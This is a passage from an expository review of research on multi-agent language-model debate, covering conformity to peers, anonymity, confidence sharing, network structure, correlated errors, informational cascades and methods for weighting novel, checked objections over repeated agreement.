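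There is some evidence that anonymity helps. For Qwen2.5-32B on the medical questions, it reduced the rate at which wrong peers overturned correct answers by 64.3% in relative terms, and the rate at which correct peers fixed wrong answers by only 14.9%. If both rates started near the overall 80%, the first would fall to about 29% and the second to about 68%, a much better trade-off than with any of the prompts in Hussain and Nielbo's experiment. Choi and colleagues picked this case as an illustration, but in most of the other combinations anonymity also reduced corrections by a smaller proportion than errors.

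Anonymity did not always remove the agents' bias toward their peers or themselves. On the medical questions, Llama-3.1-8B went from favoring its peers' answers to favoring its own by about the same amount. The model may have recognized its own reasoning, or the estimate may be imprecise.

### Do agents follow their own kind?

In groups of different models, a label may also identify a peer's developer or type. *LLMs Trust Their Own* tested whether such labels matter by showing 12 open-weight models seven peers that gave a wrong answer. Without labels, the models adopted the wrong answer in 13.3% of cases. The table shows how often they did so when all seven peers were labeled as members of the model's own group or of another group.

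| Label | Peers from own group | Peers from other group |
|---|---|---|
| Model family | 16.4% | 6.9% |
| AI or human | 17.4% | 11.8% |
| "Blue" or "Green" | 16.4% | 4.2% |

In *LLMs Trust Their Own*, 10 of the 12 models followed peers labeled as their own family more than unlabeled peers, but the average increase could have been due to chance. The evidence is stronger that models followed peers less when they were labeled as another family. That other family was always GPT, however, so the results can't show whether models discount outsiders in general or GPT in particular.

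The largest gap came from the colors, which the experimenters assigned arbitrarily. The models were therefore responding to group membership rather than any sign of reliability. A model that discounts Green's wrong answers because of group membership would probably discount Green's correct ones too.

Labels also changed the effect of a correct dissenter. Averaged over the three kinds of label, models followed a wrong majority from their own group 16.7% of the time. Adding one correct peer from the same group made no real difference, while adding one from the other group raised the rate to 21.4%. In a discussion among models from several developers, a correct objection could therefore make models more likely to accept the wrong answer. Asking the models to reason before answering removed most of these effects and lowered conformity to unlabeled peers from 13.3% to 6.7%.

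### Choosing more varied starting answers

Hiding labels doesn't help if every agent starts with the same mistake. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* addresses this by generating ten answers instead of five, then starting the debate with the five that include the greatest number of different answers. The share of questions with at least one correct starting answer rose from 79% to 91% with Qwen2.5-7B and from 74% to 90% with Llama-3.1-8B.

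This gives agents more errors they could correct through discussion, but it also weakens correct majorities. Suppose seven of ten answers to a four-option question are correct and the other three are each a different wrong option. The selection takes one answer of each kind and then one more, which leaves two correct answers and three wrong ones. The correct answer is still the most common, but its share has fallen from 70% to 40%.

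The proof that varied starting answers help assumes that having more distinct answers never makes success less likely. This assumption looks doubtful on the full MMLU, where debates that started with varied answers scored 74.3% with Qwen and 68.7% with Llama, compared with 76.4% and 71.1% for a plain vote. They did better on most of the other test sets, so the method seems to suit questions where the model's most common answer is often wrong.

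### Sharing confidence

Agents in the same study could also attach a confidence score from 0 to 10 to each answer, so that a peer who is sure would count for more than one who is guessing. In the head-counting model, each response then adds its confidence score, instead of 1, to the total for the chosen option.

Let p be the probability that an agent answers correctly, and let w_R and w_W be the average confidence of right and wrong answers. The right answer's share of the weight added over many rounds is

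p·w_R / [p·w_R + (1 − p)·w_W].

This exceeds p whenever w_R exceeds w_W. If p is two thirds, and right answers average a confidence of 8 and wrong ones 5, the right answer gets 76% of the new weight, and belief in it tends to rise. If the averages are reversed, it gets 56%, and belief in it tends to fall. If the averages are equal, its share stays at two thirds and confidence makes no difference on average.

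The drift therefore depends on whether agents are more confident in right answers than in wrong ones. An overconfident agent does no harm if it is even more confident when it is right. But if it gives nearly every answer a 9, its scores carry almost no information, and if it is most confident when it is wrong, sharing confidence spreads its mistakes faster. Language models often express high confidence in wrong answers, and *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* lists miscalibration as a limitation of its method.

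The researchers trained the models to report more useful confidence scores. The reward was proportional to log(w) for a correct answer and log(1 − w) for a wrong one, where w is the confidence rescaled to between 0 and 1. A wrong answer therefore incurs a penalty of 2.3 units at 90% confidence, but 0.9 at 60%. A second reward for answering correctly encouraged agents to use their peers' scores. Untrained agents don't necessarily use them, since claims of certainty made peers no more persuasive in Hussain and Nielbo's experiment.

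The table averages accuracy over six question sets. Every debate had five agents and five rounds.

| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Plain vote | 74.3% | 68.5% |
| Ordinary debate | 70.3% | 66.7% |
| Varied starting answers | 74.9% | 69.5% |
| Varied answers, training without confidence | 74.0% | 70.0% |
| Varied answers, training with confidence | 76.0% | 70.8% |
| Training with confidence only | 75.5% | 70.9% |

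Confidence accounts for 2.0 points of the improvement over ordinary debate for Qwen and 0.8 for Llama, based on a comparison of the two trained versions with varied answers. Most of the improvement comes from the other changes.

Using confidence appears to preserve useful correction. When debates with Qwen began from identical first answers, agents trained to use confidence corrected more wrong answers and kept more correct ones than ordinary agents. Some of these corrections may reflect better problem-solving, as with self-debate training.

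### Who hears whom

A designer can also limit how many peers each agent reads, or let one agent collect everyone's answers. Han, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Dynamics in LLM Multi-Agent Systems*, compared these arrangements in groups of seven agents that judged 448 claims from the fact-checking site Snopes. Each agent labeled a claim true (0) or false (1) and stated its confidence.

The program combined these labels y and confidence levels p into a score for each agent i:

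s = [α·p_i·y_i + (1 − α)·Σ p_j·y_j] / [α·p_i + (1 − α)·Σ p_j],

where the sums run over the peers that the agent hears. (A tiny constant in the denominator prevents division by zero.) The agent labels the claim false if s is at least 0.5. The parameter α, which is unrelated to the weights in the head-counting model, sets how much the agent's own view counts. At 0 only its peers matter, and at 1 only its own label does.

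At α = 0.75, an agent's own label weighs as much as those of three equally confident peers. If it hears only two peers, it switches only if their average confidence is more than one and a half times its own. If it hears all six, at least five must disagree before it switches. The same α therefore makes an agent far more independent in a sparse network than in a dense one.

The table shows how often groups of GPT-4o agents reached the right verdict.

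| Weight on own view (α) | Two neighbors | Six neighbors |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70% | 74% |
| 0.25 | 73% | 77% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 82% |
| 0.75 | 79% | 85% |
| 1 | 78% | 80% |
| No formula | 71% | 76% |

An α of 0.75 was also usually best for the other two models, GPT-3.5 and Llama 3.3 70B. It was best again in a star network, where six agents report to a central one that decides alone. There, the central GPT-4o agent was right 82% of the time with that setting, compared with 69% when it ignored its own view and 77% when it ignored everyone else's.

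This suggests that agents should favor their own view without disregarding their peers, but the evidence is weaker than it looks because Han and colleagues say only that the standard errors are below 9 points, and many of the differences are smaller than that. The parameter also doesn't fully control how independent the agents are. At α = 1, the formula gives peers no influence, yet groups with this setting generally reached unanimity fastest, after an average of 2.9 rounds for GPT-4o agents with six neighbors. The agents were probably still influencing one another through the text they read.

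Groups with more connections agreed faster. At α = 0.75, GPT-4o groups took 5.1 rounds to become unanimous with two neighbors and 3.4 with six. Han and colleagues warn that dense networks also raise the risk of "wrong-but-sure cascades", in which a group quickly settles on an error with high confidence. On average, though, the denser groups were at least as accurate as the sparse ones. Sparse networks may still be useful because slower agreement gives an observer more time to notice a dispute.

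### Learning which peers to read

In a fixed network, each agent has the same neighbors on every question. *Group Perspective Matters* (Wu, Song and colleagues, 2026) introduced DEAR, a system that chooses each agent's neighbors again after every round. DEAR trains two small controllers by reinforcement learning and leaves the language models unchanged.

DEAR first scores the similarity of every pair of responses from 0 to 1. It converts their conclusions and reasoning into lists of numbers that represent meaning, then averages the similarity of the conclusions and the similarity of the reasoning. In a group of V agents, if an agent's similarity scores add up to E, its uncertainty is V / (E + V). DEAR divides the rest, E / (E + V), among the agent's peers in proportion to their scores. For example, if an agent in a group of five has scores that add up to 3, its uncertainty is 5/8 and its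 four peers share the other 3/8.

One controller takes these values for the whole group and decides, for each pair of agents, whether one will see the other's response. The second controller sets how random each agent's next response will be. More randomness can help an agent find a new answer, but it makes the agent less likely to give its most probable one. Both controllers earn a reward only if the group's final answer is correct.

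This reward penalizes blocking a useful correction as much as letting an error spread, so it doesn't favor stubbornness. Wu and colleagues report higher accuracy with less generated text on four sets of mathematics problems and four of general questions. But accuracy alone doesn't show whether the system overturned wrong majorities or mainly protected correct ones.

The controllers also see only how similar the responses are, not their content. In the cube example, three agents that make the same mistake look to a controller much like three agents that share a correct solution. A controller can learn that a certain pattern of disagreement usually favors one side, but it can't find the missing 13.

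### Building trust from a record

An agent can also choose between peers by how well they did before. *Epistemic Context Learning* (Zhou, Song and colleagues, 2026) gives the agent a history of earlier questions and each peer's responses. An agent that can't judge the current answers may still be able to tell which peers made mistakes on the earlier questions.

Their first experiments showed that agents make little use of such a history by default. The agent had two peers, one always right and one always wrong, and saw five earlier rounds. After reinforcement learning, Qwen2.5-3B solved 86.5% of mathematics problems when it could also read the peers' current reasoning. Zhou and colleagues then swapped the peers on the final question, so that the one with the poor record was right. An agent that relied on the record should have followed the wrong peer, but accuracy fell only to 81.1%.

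Zhou and colleagues consider this a failure to learn trust, but it is mostly good for truth-tracking, because the agent usually found the correct answer even when the peer who gave it had a poor record. The agent did much worse when both peers were wrong, solving 48.7% of the problems if it could read their reasoning and 5.4% if it saw only their answers. The same model trained without peers solved 64.9%. The agent had learned to pick between its peers' answers and often failed to reject both.

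Epistemic Context Learning makes the agent use the record by splitting its work into two stages. The agent first reads only the record and writes a profile of each peer's reliability. It then receives this profile with the new question and the peers' current answers, but no longer sees the record. One version also rewards the agent during training for correctly naming the more reliable peer.

The split helped even without training. When the agent could read its peers' reasoning, Qwen2.5-3B improved from 56.7% to 67.6% on mathematics and from 66.2% to 74.3% on programming problems. Zhou and colleagues report that with training, a model with 4 billion parameters outperformed one with 30 billion that had no access to the history, and leading models came close to 100%. But if one peer is always right, an agent can score 100% by identifying and copying it. These scores show that models can learn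 whom to trust, but they are weaker evidence of how models would handle peers who are each right some of the time.

A record of each peer's reliability is a better guide than the labels in *LLMs Trust Their Own*, where merely calling wrong peers "safety-aligned" raised conformity from 13.3% to 19.6%. The record can still block useful corrections, because an agent that trusts it will tend to dismiss a usually unreliable peer even when that peer is right. It also helps only if the peers differ in reliability. Five copies of one model with the same instructions would have nearly the same record, so the agent would have no reason to prefer one over another.

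## Why might a new objection deserve more weight than another confirmation?

Peers with equally good records can send messages that add different amounts of evidence. Probability theory offers a way to compare a confirmation, such as a third answer of 18 in the cube example, with a new objection, such as the first mention of the missing 13.

### How far one message should move a group

The usual measure of a message's evidence is its likelihood ratio. This is the probability that the message appears if the leading answer is right, divided by the probability that it appears if the answer is wrong. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds by this ratio:

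odds after = odds before × P(message | answer right) / P(message | answer wrong).

A likelihood ratio above 1 supports the answer, and a ratio below 1 counts against it. A message that is equally likely whether the answer is right or wrong has a ratio of 1 and should not change confidence in the answer, however persuasive it sounds.

Suppose a question has two options and the first agent is right 70% of the time. The odds that its answer is right are 0.7/0.3, or 2.33. Four more agents then agree. If each works independently and is also right 70% of the time, it agrees with a right answer 70% of the time and with a wrong one 30% of the time. Each confirmation therefore multiplies the odds by 2.33, and the four together raise the probability that the answer is right from 70% to 98.6%.

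Now suppose each of the four other agents copies the first agent's answer 80% of the time and works independently otherwise. Each agrees with a right answer with probability 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.94, and with a wrong one with probability 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.86. The ratio is 0.94/0.86, or about 1.09, so all four confirmations raise the probability that the first answer is right to only 77%.

Next, someone raises a kind of objection that appears 60% of the time when the answer is wrong. Its effect depends on how often that kind of objection appears when the answer is right.

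| What the group has heard | Probability that the answer is right |
|---|---|
| First agent only | 70% |
| Four independent confirmations | 98.6% |
| Four mostly copied confirmations | 77% |
| The same, plus an objection that appears against 10% of right answers | 36% |
| The same, plus an objection that appears against 50% of right answers | 73.5% |

It would take about 20 more copied confirmations to cancel the first objection, but only two to cancel the second. In this group, an objection should overturn the answer only if it is raised against fewer than 18% of right answers. If the four confirmations were independent, even the stronger objection would lower the probability that the answer is right only from 98.6% to 92%. A novelty weight that ignored whether confirmations were copied or independent would therefore give the objection too much influence in some groups.

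The absence of an objection is evidence too. With the first set of rates, a discussion without one has a ratio of 0.9/0.4, or 2.25, which is almost as much support as an independent vote. If half of the agents with an objection withhold it, whether or not it is sound, the ratio falls to about 1.4. A voiced objection keeps its full weight, because withholding halves both of its rates.

The same reasoning shows when a plain vote is justified. In *Beyond Majority Voting*, Ai, Pan and colleagues (2026) prove that for independent answers to a two-option question, the best rule weights each vote by ln[x/(1 − x)], where x is the agent's accuracy. An agent that is right 90% of the time gets a weight of 2.20, one that is right 70% of the time gets 0.85, and one that guesses gets zero. If all agents are equally accurate, the rule becomes a majority vote. Copied confirmations are not independent, so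 a majority vote gives them far more weight than their evidence justifies.

The argument applies to both sides of a discussion. An agent that agrees with the answer 31 and shows that 7 × 11 × 13 is 1001 adds evidence as well as confirmation. Once one agent has pointed out the missing 13, a second agent that repeats the point adds little.

### When agreement stops carrying information

*A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) shows that a long run of agreement can contain almost no evidence even when everyone reasons correctly. In its model, people decide one after another whether to adopt something. Each person has a private signal that is right with probability p, and sees earlier people's choices but not their signals.

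The first person follows their signal. The second does the same if the two signals agree, and otherwise tosses a coin. If the first two both adopt, the third adopts even with a contrary signal, because the two earlier choices outweigh it. The fourth person can work out that the third would have adopted with either signal, so they learn nothing from that choice and adopt for the same reason, as does everyone after them. This is called an informational cascade, and it can happen even if nobody wants to conform.

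In a very long line, the probability that the cascade settles on the right choice is

p(p + 1) / [2(1 − p + p²)].

If each person's own evidence is right with probability p = 0.7, a cascade settles on the right choice about 75% of the time, only five points better than the first person alone. A majority of five independent votes would be right 84% of the time. Once a cascade has started, the odds that the popular choice is right stay at about 3 to 1, however many more people join.

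A small amount of new information can therefore break a cascade. Suppose p is 0.7 and a public report that is right 69% of the time contradicts the popular choice. The odds fall from about 3 to 1 to 1.4 to 1, so the popular choice is still more likely to be right. But the next person with a contrary signal will now act on it, and choices will start to reveal private information again. In a discussion, an objection could similarly help beyond its own likelihood ratio, by giving the other agents a reason to rely on their own work.

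Bikhchandani and colleagues calculated the effect of occasional public signals for p = 0.75. Without them, the 1,000th person was in a correct cascade 81% of the time. An average of one public signal per 1,000 people raised this to 86%, and an average of ten raised it to 98%. The calculation assumed that public signals were as reliable as private ones, but objections in a debate are probably less reliable.

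The cascade model best fits discussions in which agents take turns, such as those that Kaesberg and colleagues studied. If all agents answer before reading one another's answers, no cascade can form in the first round. The model also assumes that people see only one another's choices, but agents in a debate read one another's reasons too.

People in a cascade know that later choices add no information. In *Persuasion bias, social influence, and uni-dimensional opinions*, DeMarzo, Vayanos and Zwiebel (2003) model people who treat repeated information as new, an error they call persuasion bias. Suppose an agent hears a claim from a peer who is right 70% of the time, and two others then pass on the same claim. The agent's confidence should stay at 70%. If it treats the three messages as independent evidence, its confidence rises to 93%.

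In this model, a person's influence on the group depends on how well connected they are as well as how accurate they are. Choi and colleagues' head-counting agent makes the same error whenever it counts a peer that only restates what that peer read in the previous round. A novelty weight can correct for this by counting restatements at close to zero.

### Agreement between models that never spoke

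Agents can make the same mistake without copying one another. The political scientist Krishna Ladha extended Condorcet's jury theorem to correlated votes in 1992. Researchers now measure how strongly the errors of different language models correlate.

The largest comparison, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), used answers from two public leaderboards with 71 and 349 models. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on the first leaderboard and 42% on the second. Random choices among the wrong options would have matched 33% and 13% of the time. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures.

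The effect can be larger in specialized subjects. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4%, so in most cases where the majority was wrong, at least one dissenter was correct, though some may have guessed.

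A common summary is the effective number of votes,

n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ],

where n is the number of models and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. As n grows, this number approaches 1/ρ and never exceeds it. *Odds Law* (2026) adds that if some questions push the average voter below 50% accuracy, a large group will get those questions wrong however many voters join.

Three studies applied this formula to panels of language models that judged texts without discussing them. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had models choose the better of two responses. *SynthAVE* (2026) combined models and prompts into 21 judges that checked product descriptions for online shops.

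| Panel | Average error correlation | Effective votes |
|---|---|---|
| Nine models from seven families (Kohli) | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| Ten judges built from five open-weight models (Hossain and colleagues) | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 (Hossain and colleagues) | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| 21 judges (*SynthAVE*) | 0.36 | 2.6 |

The three frontier models were each right 91% to 93% of the time, but they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. Hossain and colleagues caution that the effective number of votes measures lost information and does not predict how accurate a majority vote will be. The *SynthAVE* panel, for example, still outperformed each of its judges.

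Kohli's results also allow a rough estimate of how much each confirmation adds. A single judge was right about 68% of the time, or odds of about 2 to 1. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, or odds of 10 to 1. The other eight judges together multiplied the odds by a little less than 5, or about 1.2 each. If the judges' errors had been independent and split evenly between the two wrong labels, each would have multiplied the odds by about 4, and Kohli calculates that unanimous verdicts would have been right 99.99% of the time. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) points out that a user who sees only the verdicts can't distinguish a unanimously wrong panel from a unanimously right one.

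Repeated answers from a single model can be even weaker evidence. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) examined sets of 50 answers that GPT-4.1, a 2025 model, gave to the same GPQA question. In 77% of the sets, at least 80% of the answers agreed, and in 48% of those sets the majority answer was wrong. Smaller checks suggested that GPT and Claude models share some of these errors.

Shared errors strengthen the case for discounting confirmations, but they also make useful objections rarer. All nine of Kohli's judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. If every agent has the same blind spot, none is likely to raise the objection that would expose it. A lack of objections then supports the answer less than the earlier calculation suggests.

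### Do different models give more independent opinions?

Using models from different developers can make answers more independent, but the benefit varies. In *SynthAVE*, the average error correlation was 0.53 within model families and 0.34 between them. Hossain and colleagues found almost no gap among frontier models, where the correlation was 0.42 across providers and 0.40 among three Gemini models.

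The correlation between frontier and open-weight models was much lower, averaging 0.07. Adding five open-weight judges to six frontier ones raised the effective number of votes from 1.9 to 3.8 and the accuracy of the majority from 90.0% to 91.5%. But a vote among just GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 was right 93.3% of the time, since weaker models make more errors, even if those errors are different.

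Models whose answers differ more in meaning do not necessarily make more independent errors. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, compared how 38 models answered open-ended prompts, then measured how often each pair gave the same wrong answer on ten other sets of questions. On a scale where zero is the rate expected by chance, pairs whose open-ended answers were most similar in meaning scored 0.141, and the least similar pairs scored 0.139.

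A second measure, which compresses two models' responses together and separately to see how many patterns they share after correcting for the characters they use, did better. Shared errors fell from 0.167 among the most similar pairs to 0.086 among the least similar. Tieman and Markou did not test whether choosing dissimilar models improves a group. Their results concern models rather than single messages, but they give reason for caution about scoring novelty by difference in meaning, because an argument can be new to the discussion and still come from a shared misconception.

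### New arguments persuade, but are they true?

According to persuasive-arguments theory, which the psychologists Eugene Burnstein and Amiram Vinokur defended in 1977, discussion changes people's positions by exposing them to persuasive arguments they had not considered. An argument that everyone already knows should therefore have little effect, however many people repeat it. The theory also explains how a group can become more extreme. If most of the available arguments favor the side its members already lean toward, they mostly hear new reasons for that side.

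In *The Role of Persuasion in Deliberative Opinion Change*, Westwood (2015) recorded who said what to whom in the small groups of a nationally representative deliberative event. Well-justified arguments that people addressed directly to one another consistently predicted changes of opinion. This supports the view that people respond to reasons, but their new opinions are not necessarily closer to the truth. Language models can also persuade one another with unsound arguments. In *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, GPT-4o often accepted plausible but false explanations.

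Persuasive-arguments theory therefore describes how much a new argument moves people, while the likelihood ratio describes how much it should. These amounts can differ widely when false arguments are easy to produce.

### Objections made on request

A language model can produce a plausible objection to almost any answer when asked. If a designer tells one agent to object every time, the objection appears whether the answer is right or wrong. Its likelihood ratio is 1, so its appearance alone should not change confidence in the answer. A rule that rewards novelty would still give the objection a high weight if no one had raised it before.

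*More Debate, Same Evidence* (Ji, 2026) provides the closest evidence on how often models object to correct statements. Three copies of GPT-5.5 Chat judged whether a text supported a claim. One acted as a skeptic who looked for contradictions and gaps, one as an advocate for the claim, and one as an expert on its subject. They first answered separately, then read one another's arguments and answered again.

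On a test set of 120 claims, half of them supported by the text, the panel misjudged 49 under the original instructions and all seven rewritten versions. In 40 of these cases, it rejected a supported claim, so it wrongly rejected at least two thirds of the supported claims. Even if it also rejected every unsupported claim, a rejection would be at most 1.5 times as likely for an unsupported claim as for a supported one, far below the ratio of 6 in the favorable version of the illustration. The test set is small, and these were verdicts of the whole panel rather than objections from the skeptic alone.

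The most successful rewrite told the skeptic to reject unsupported claims instead of abstaining, and not to reject valid paraphrases or direct inferences. Accuracy rose from 53.3% to 59.2%, but with seven rewrites tested, the gain could be due to chance. All seven additional correct answers replaced abstentions, so the new instructions made the panel more decisive without giving it new evidence.

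The second round also contained little new material, and new material was not a sign of accuracy. Across 3,000 of the agents' explanations, a measure of informativeness correlated with correctness at −0.21. Ji suggests that agents add more new material on difficult questions, where they are more often wrong, so the correlation doesn't show that new arguments caused errors. But it gives no reason to trust an argument just because it is new.

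Assigning a model the role of skeptic did not reliably make it an independent critic. The correlation between the skeptic's errors and the advocate's ranged from 0.29 on one set of claims to 0.98 on another.

Checking can restore the value of an objection made on request. Suppose a checker upholds the objection 60% of the time when the answer is wrong and 10% of the time when the answer is right. An upheld objection then has the same effect as the stronger objection in the illustration, even though the group always receives an objection. If the checker upholds 50% of objections to right answers instead of 10%, most of that effect disappears. The objection's weight therefore has to depend on the result of the check. A second copy of the same model may be a poor checker because it can share the error.

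In mathematics, running a program is one way to make the check more independent. Ma and Zhang (2026), in *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?*, tested three open reasoning models on 150 competition problems. They took a majority vote over 16 responses, then let another method replace the winning answer. Further reasoning by the same model rarely replaced it. Running programs corrected more errors than it introduced, whatever level of agreement the researchers required before allowing a replacement. However, replacements at the strictest levels were too rare to judge their reliability.

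Ma and Zhang also found that when the vote was wrong, the correct answer was often missing from the original responses. Giving more weight to an objection can't select an answer that nobody has proposed, so the objection has to lead an agent to work out a new one.

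## How can novelty be scored, and does weighting it improve answers?

To give a checked objection more weight than repeated agreement, a program first has to tell the two apart in ordinary text. Researchers have built most of the parts for this separately. Together they would form a procedure with five steps:

1. A language model splits each message into claims that make sense on their own.
2. The program compares each claim with every claim already made.
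3. It discards the repeats.
4. A checker tests what remains, for example by running a calculation or consulting a source.
5. The group changes its confidence in the leading answer only when an objection passes the check.

A simple weight for a claim c multiplies its novelty by its validity:

w(c) = [1 − highest similarity between c and any earlier claim] × v(c).

Both the similarity and the validity score v run from 0 to 1.

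### Four messages about a cube

In the cube problem, suppose the discussion already contains the claims that two pairs of opposite faces add up to 7 and 11, and that the answer is 18. Four messages then arrive:

- Confirmation: "I agree that the answer is 18."
- Paraphrase: "One pair of opposite faces makes 7 and another makes 11."
- False objection: "Each face touches four corners, so the six integers must add up to a multiple of four."
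- True objection: "7 × 11 is only 77, so a third sum, 13, is missing."

The similarity and validity scores in this table are invented for illustration.

| Message | Highest similarity | Novelty | Validity | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmation | 1.00 | 0.00 | any | 0.00 |
| Paraphrase | 0.90 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.10 |
| False objection | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| True objection | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.54 |

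The false objection is the most novel of the four because the true one reuses the numbers 7 and 11, so only the validity check can rank the true one higher. A checker can reject the false objection by testing a cube with a 1 on every face, whose total of 6 is not a multiple of four. A checker that scores only how plausible the argument sounds might give it a validity of 0.80, and its weight would then be 0.64, higher than the true objection's. The mistake would be just as damaging in a group that had the right answer, 31, because that isn't a multiple of four either.

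The program still has to use the weight to adjust its confidence. One option is to raise the objection's likelihood ratio to the power of its weight. In the earlier illustration, an objection six times as common against wrong answers as against right ones lowered the probability that the leading answer was right from 77% to 36%. With a weight of 0.54, the same objection would lower it only to 56%, and the group would still favor 18.

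Most of that discount comes from wording, since the objection has to mention 7 and 11 to correct the answer based on them. Novelty therefore seems better for deciding whether a claim is a repeat than for scaling its effect. If the program keeps every claim that isn't a repeat and weights it by validity alone, the true objection lowers the probability to 40%.

### Comparing claims instead of words

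*CIG* (Chen, Lau and Frermann, 2026) describes a system that compares claims in human discussions. The title stands for Conversational Information Gain, the degree to which a contribution advances a group's understanding of its topic. A language model splits each contribution into separate claims and removes the hedges, so "transport may cost too much" becomes "transport costs too much". The system then retrieves the most similar earlier claims, and a model classifies whether the new claim is equivalent to one of them, implies it, follows from it, contradicts it or does none of these.

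This comparison can detect contradictions that a similarity score may miss. "The third sum is 13" and "the third sum is not 13" share nearly all their words, so a program that discards similar sentences could delete the second as a repeat of the first. Chen and colleagues' system records the contradiction as a change.

However, it does so only when a speaker contradicts their own earlier claim. If a second speaker repeats the claim, the system stores it again under the second speaker's name. This works for recording what each person believes, but novelty weighting would require comparing claims across speakers. Otherwise, every confirmation from a new agent would count as new.

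Chen and colleagues also had people rate contributions on three qualities, each on a scale of 1 to 4. Novelty is how much the contribution adds to what the group already knows, relevance is how directly it concerns the topic, and implication scope is how far its message extends beyond the case at hand. A general principle has a wider scope than a personal anecdote. The ratings covered 80 excerpts from televised debates and community meetings.

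Novelty and relevance explained most of the differences in how informative people found a contribution, while scope added little. Scope's small role suits factual questions, where a decisive objection, such as the missing 13, may concern only one problem. When Chen and colleagues combined GPT-5's ratings of individual claims to predict the human judgments, the best method used the lowest of the three ratings, so a new but irrelevant claim counted as uninformative. Multiplying novelty by validity has a similar effect, because a claim that scores near zero on either one gets little weight.

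The measurements also show how hard it is to score novelty without much computation. Counts of new words correlated at 0.60 with human ratings of informativeness. The number of changes a contribution made to the stored claims correlated at 0.72, but the contribution's length did almost as well, at 0.70. A novelty score that agrees with human ratings could therefore end up rewarding long messages.

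When GPT-5 knew the history of the discussion, its novelty ratings were about as close to the average human rating as a typical annotator's were. When it saw only the topic of a televised debate, its ratings differed by an average of 0.76 points from those it gave with a summary of the earlier discussion. The difference was 0.65 points when it saw the three latest contributions and 0.35 when it saw the full transcript. A program that compares a message only with the last few messages would often mistake an old point for a new one.

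None of these ratings measure whether a claim is true. For example, the false claim that the six integers must add up to a multiple of four would still count as new and relevant to the cube discussion.

### Removing repeated arguments

*ARGORA* (Jin, Kim and colleagues, 2026) applies a filter for repeats to discussions among language models. Several "expert" agents first answer a question independently, and then all of them give reasons for or against each answer. The other experts review each reason, and its author can rebut their attacks. The program arranges these arguments in a tree under each answer and marks every link as support or attack.

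Before adding a candidate argument, the program measures how similar it is in meaning to other arguments. It rejects any candidate whose similarity to an argument one level higher in the tree exceeds 0.7. It then checks the remaining candidates, from least to most similar, and drops any that are too close to one it has already kept under the same parent. If every candidate fails the first test, the program keeps the least similar one.

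Another model, the orchestrator, gives each argument a starting score w between 0 and 1. The program works from the ends of the tree toward the answer and adjusts each score for the arguments attached to it. Under the default rule, let

a = (product of 1 − s over all attacks) − (product of 1 − s over all supports),

where s is the strength of each attached argument. The new strength is w + (1 − w)a if a is positive and w(1 + a) if it is negative.

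Suppose the answer 18 starts at 0.6 and has one supporting argument of strength 0.5 and one attacking argument of strength 0.8. Then a is 0.2 − 0.5 = −0.3, and the answer's strength falls to 0.42. If two more agents restate the supporting argument and the program counts all three, a becomes 0.2 − 0.125 = 0.075 and the strength rises to 0.63, even though nobody has answered the attack. Removing the copies brings the strength back to 0.42, but a paraphrase with a similarity of 0.69 would pass the filter and count in full.

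Jin and colleagues tested the system with three GPT-4o-mini experts on seven sets of questions. They compared the answer with the highest starting score to the answer that won after the program adjusted the scores. Across all 2,454 questions, the adjustment corrected 84 wrong answers but made 56 right ones wrong, a net gain of 1.1 percentage points. With five GPT-5-mini experts and five of the question sets, it corrected 75 answers and made 52 wrong. Both tests showed a net gain, but these totals do not isolate the filter's contribution.

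A separate experiment varied the filter's threshold on the science questions of GPQA-Diamond. Accuracy rose modestly when the filter let more arguments through, while running time rose steeply. With no filter, GPT-4o-mini could not reliably finish because the discussions became too long for it. Removing repeats therefore made the system practical to run, but there was no sign that it made the answers more accurate. A looser filter lets through both distinct arguments and paraphrases, so the experiment doesn't show which produced the gain.

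Jin and colleagues also replaced all the orchestrator's starting scores with 0.5, leaving the arguments and their links unchanged. Accuracy fell on all seven question sets, by 0.4 to 3.1 points. This is their closest test of the validity score v, and it suggests that assessing each argument improves accuracy beyond what the pattern of support and attack achieves alone. But the orchestrator also scored the answers themselves, so some of the benefit may have come from its own ability to solve the questions.

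### Ruling on challenges and rebuttals

*Multi-Agent Debate for Belief Optimization in Defeasible Domains* (Giovannelli and Kent, 2026) describes CHAL, a system in which an adjudicator decides whether objections succeed. The debating agents argue from different philosophical outlooks, but the adjudicator judges their challenges and rebuttals by a fixed standard, scoring logic and ethics separately and combining the scores with weights that the user sets. For a factual question, the user could set the weight on ethics to zero.

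Each agent keeps a structured record of its position, with a strength from 0 to 1 for each definition, assumption, piece of evidence and claim. No claim can be stronger than the weakest item it depends on. In the cube problem, the claim that the total is 18 depends on the assumption that 7 and 11 are the only sums. If the missing 13 reduces the strength of that assumption to 0.1, the claim's strength can be at most 0.1. One sound objection can therefore defeat an answer no matter how many agents hold it.

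However, an agent can raise CHAL's score for its whole position by repeating itself. The score is the average strength of the agent's n claims multiplied by n/(n + 1), which rewards positions that rest on more claims. A position with one claim of strength 0.9 scores 0.45. If the agent rewords that claim and the program accepts it as a second claim of the same strength, the score rises to 0.60. A rule like this needs to filter out paraphrases before counting claims.

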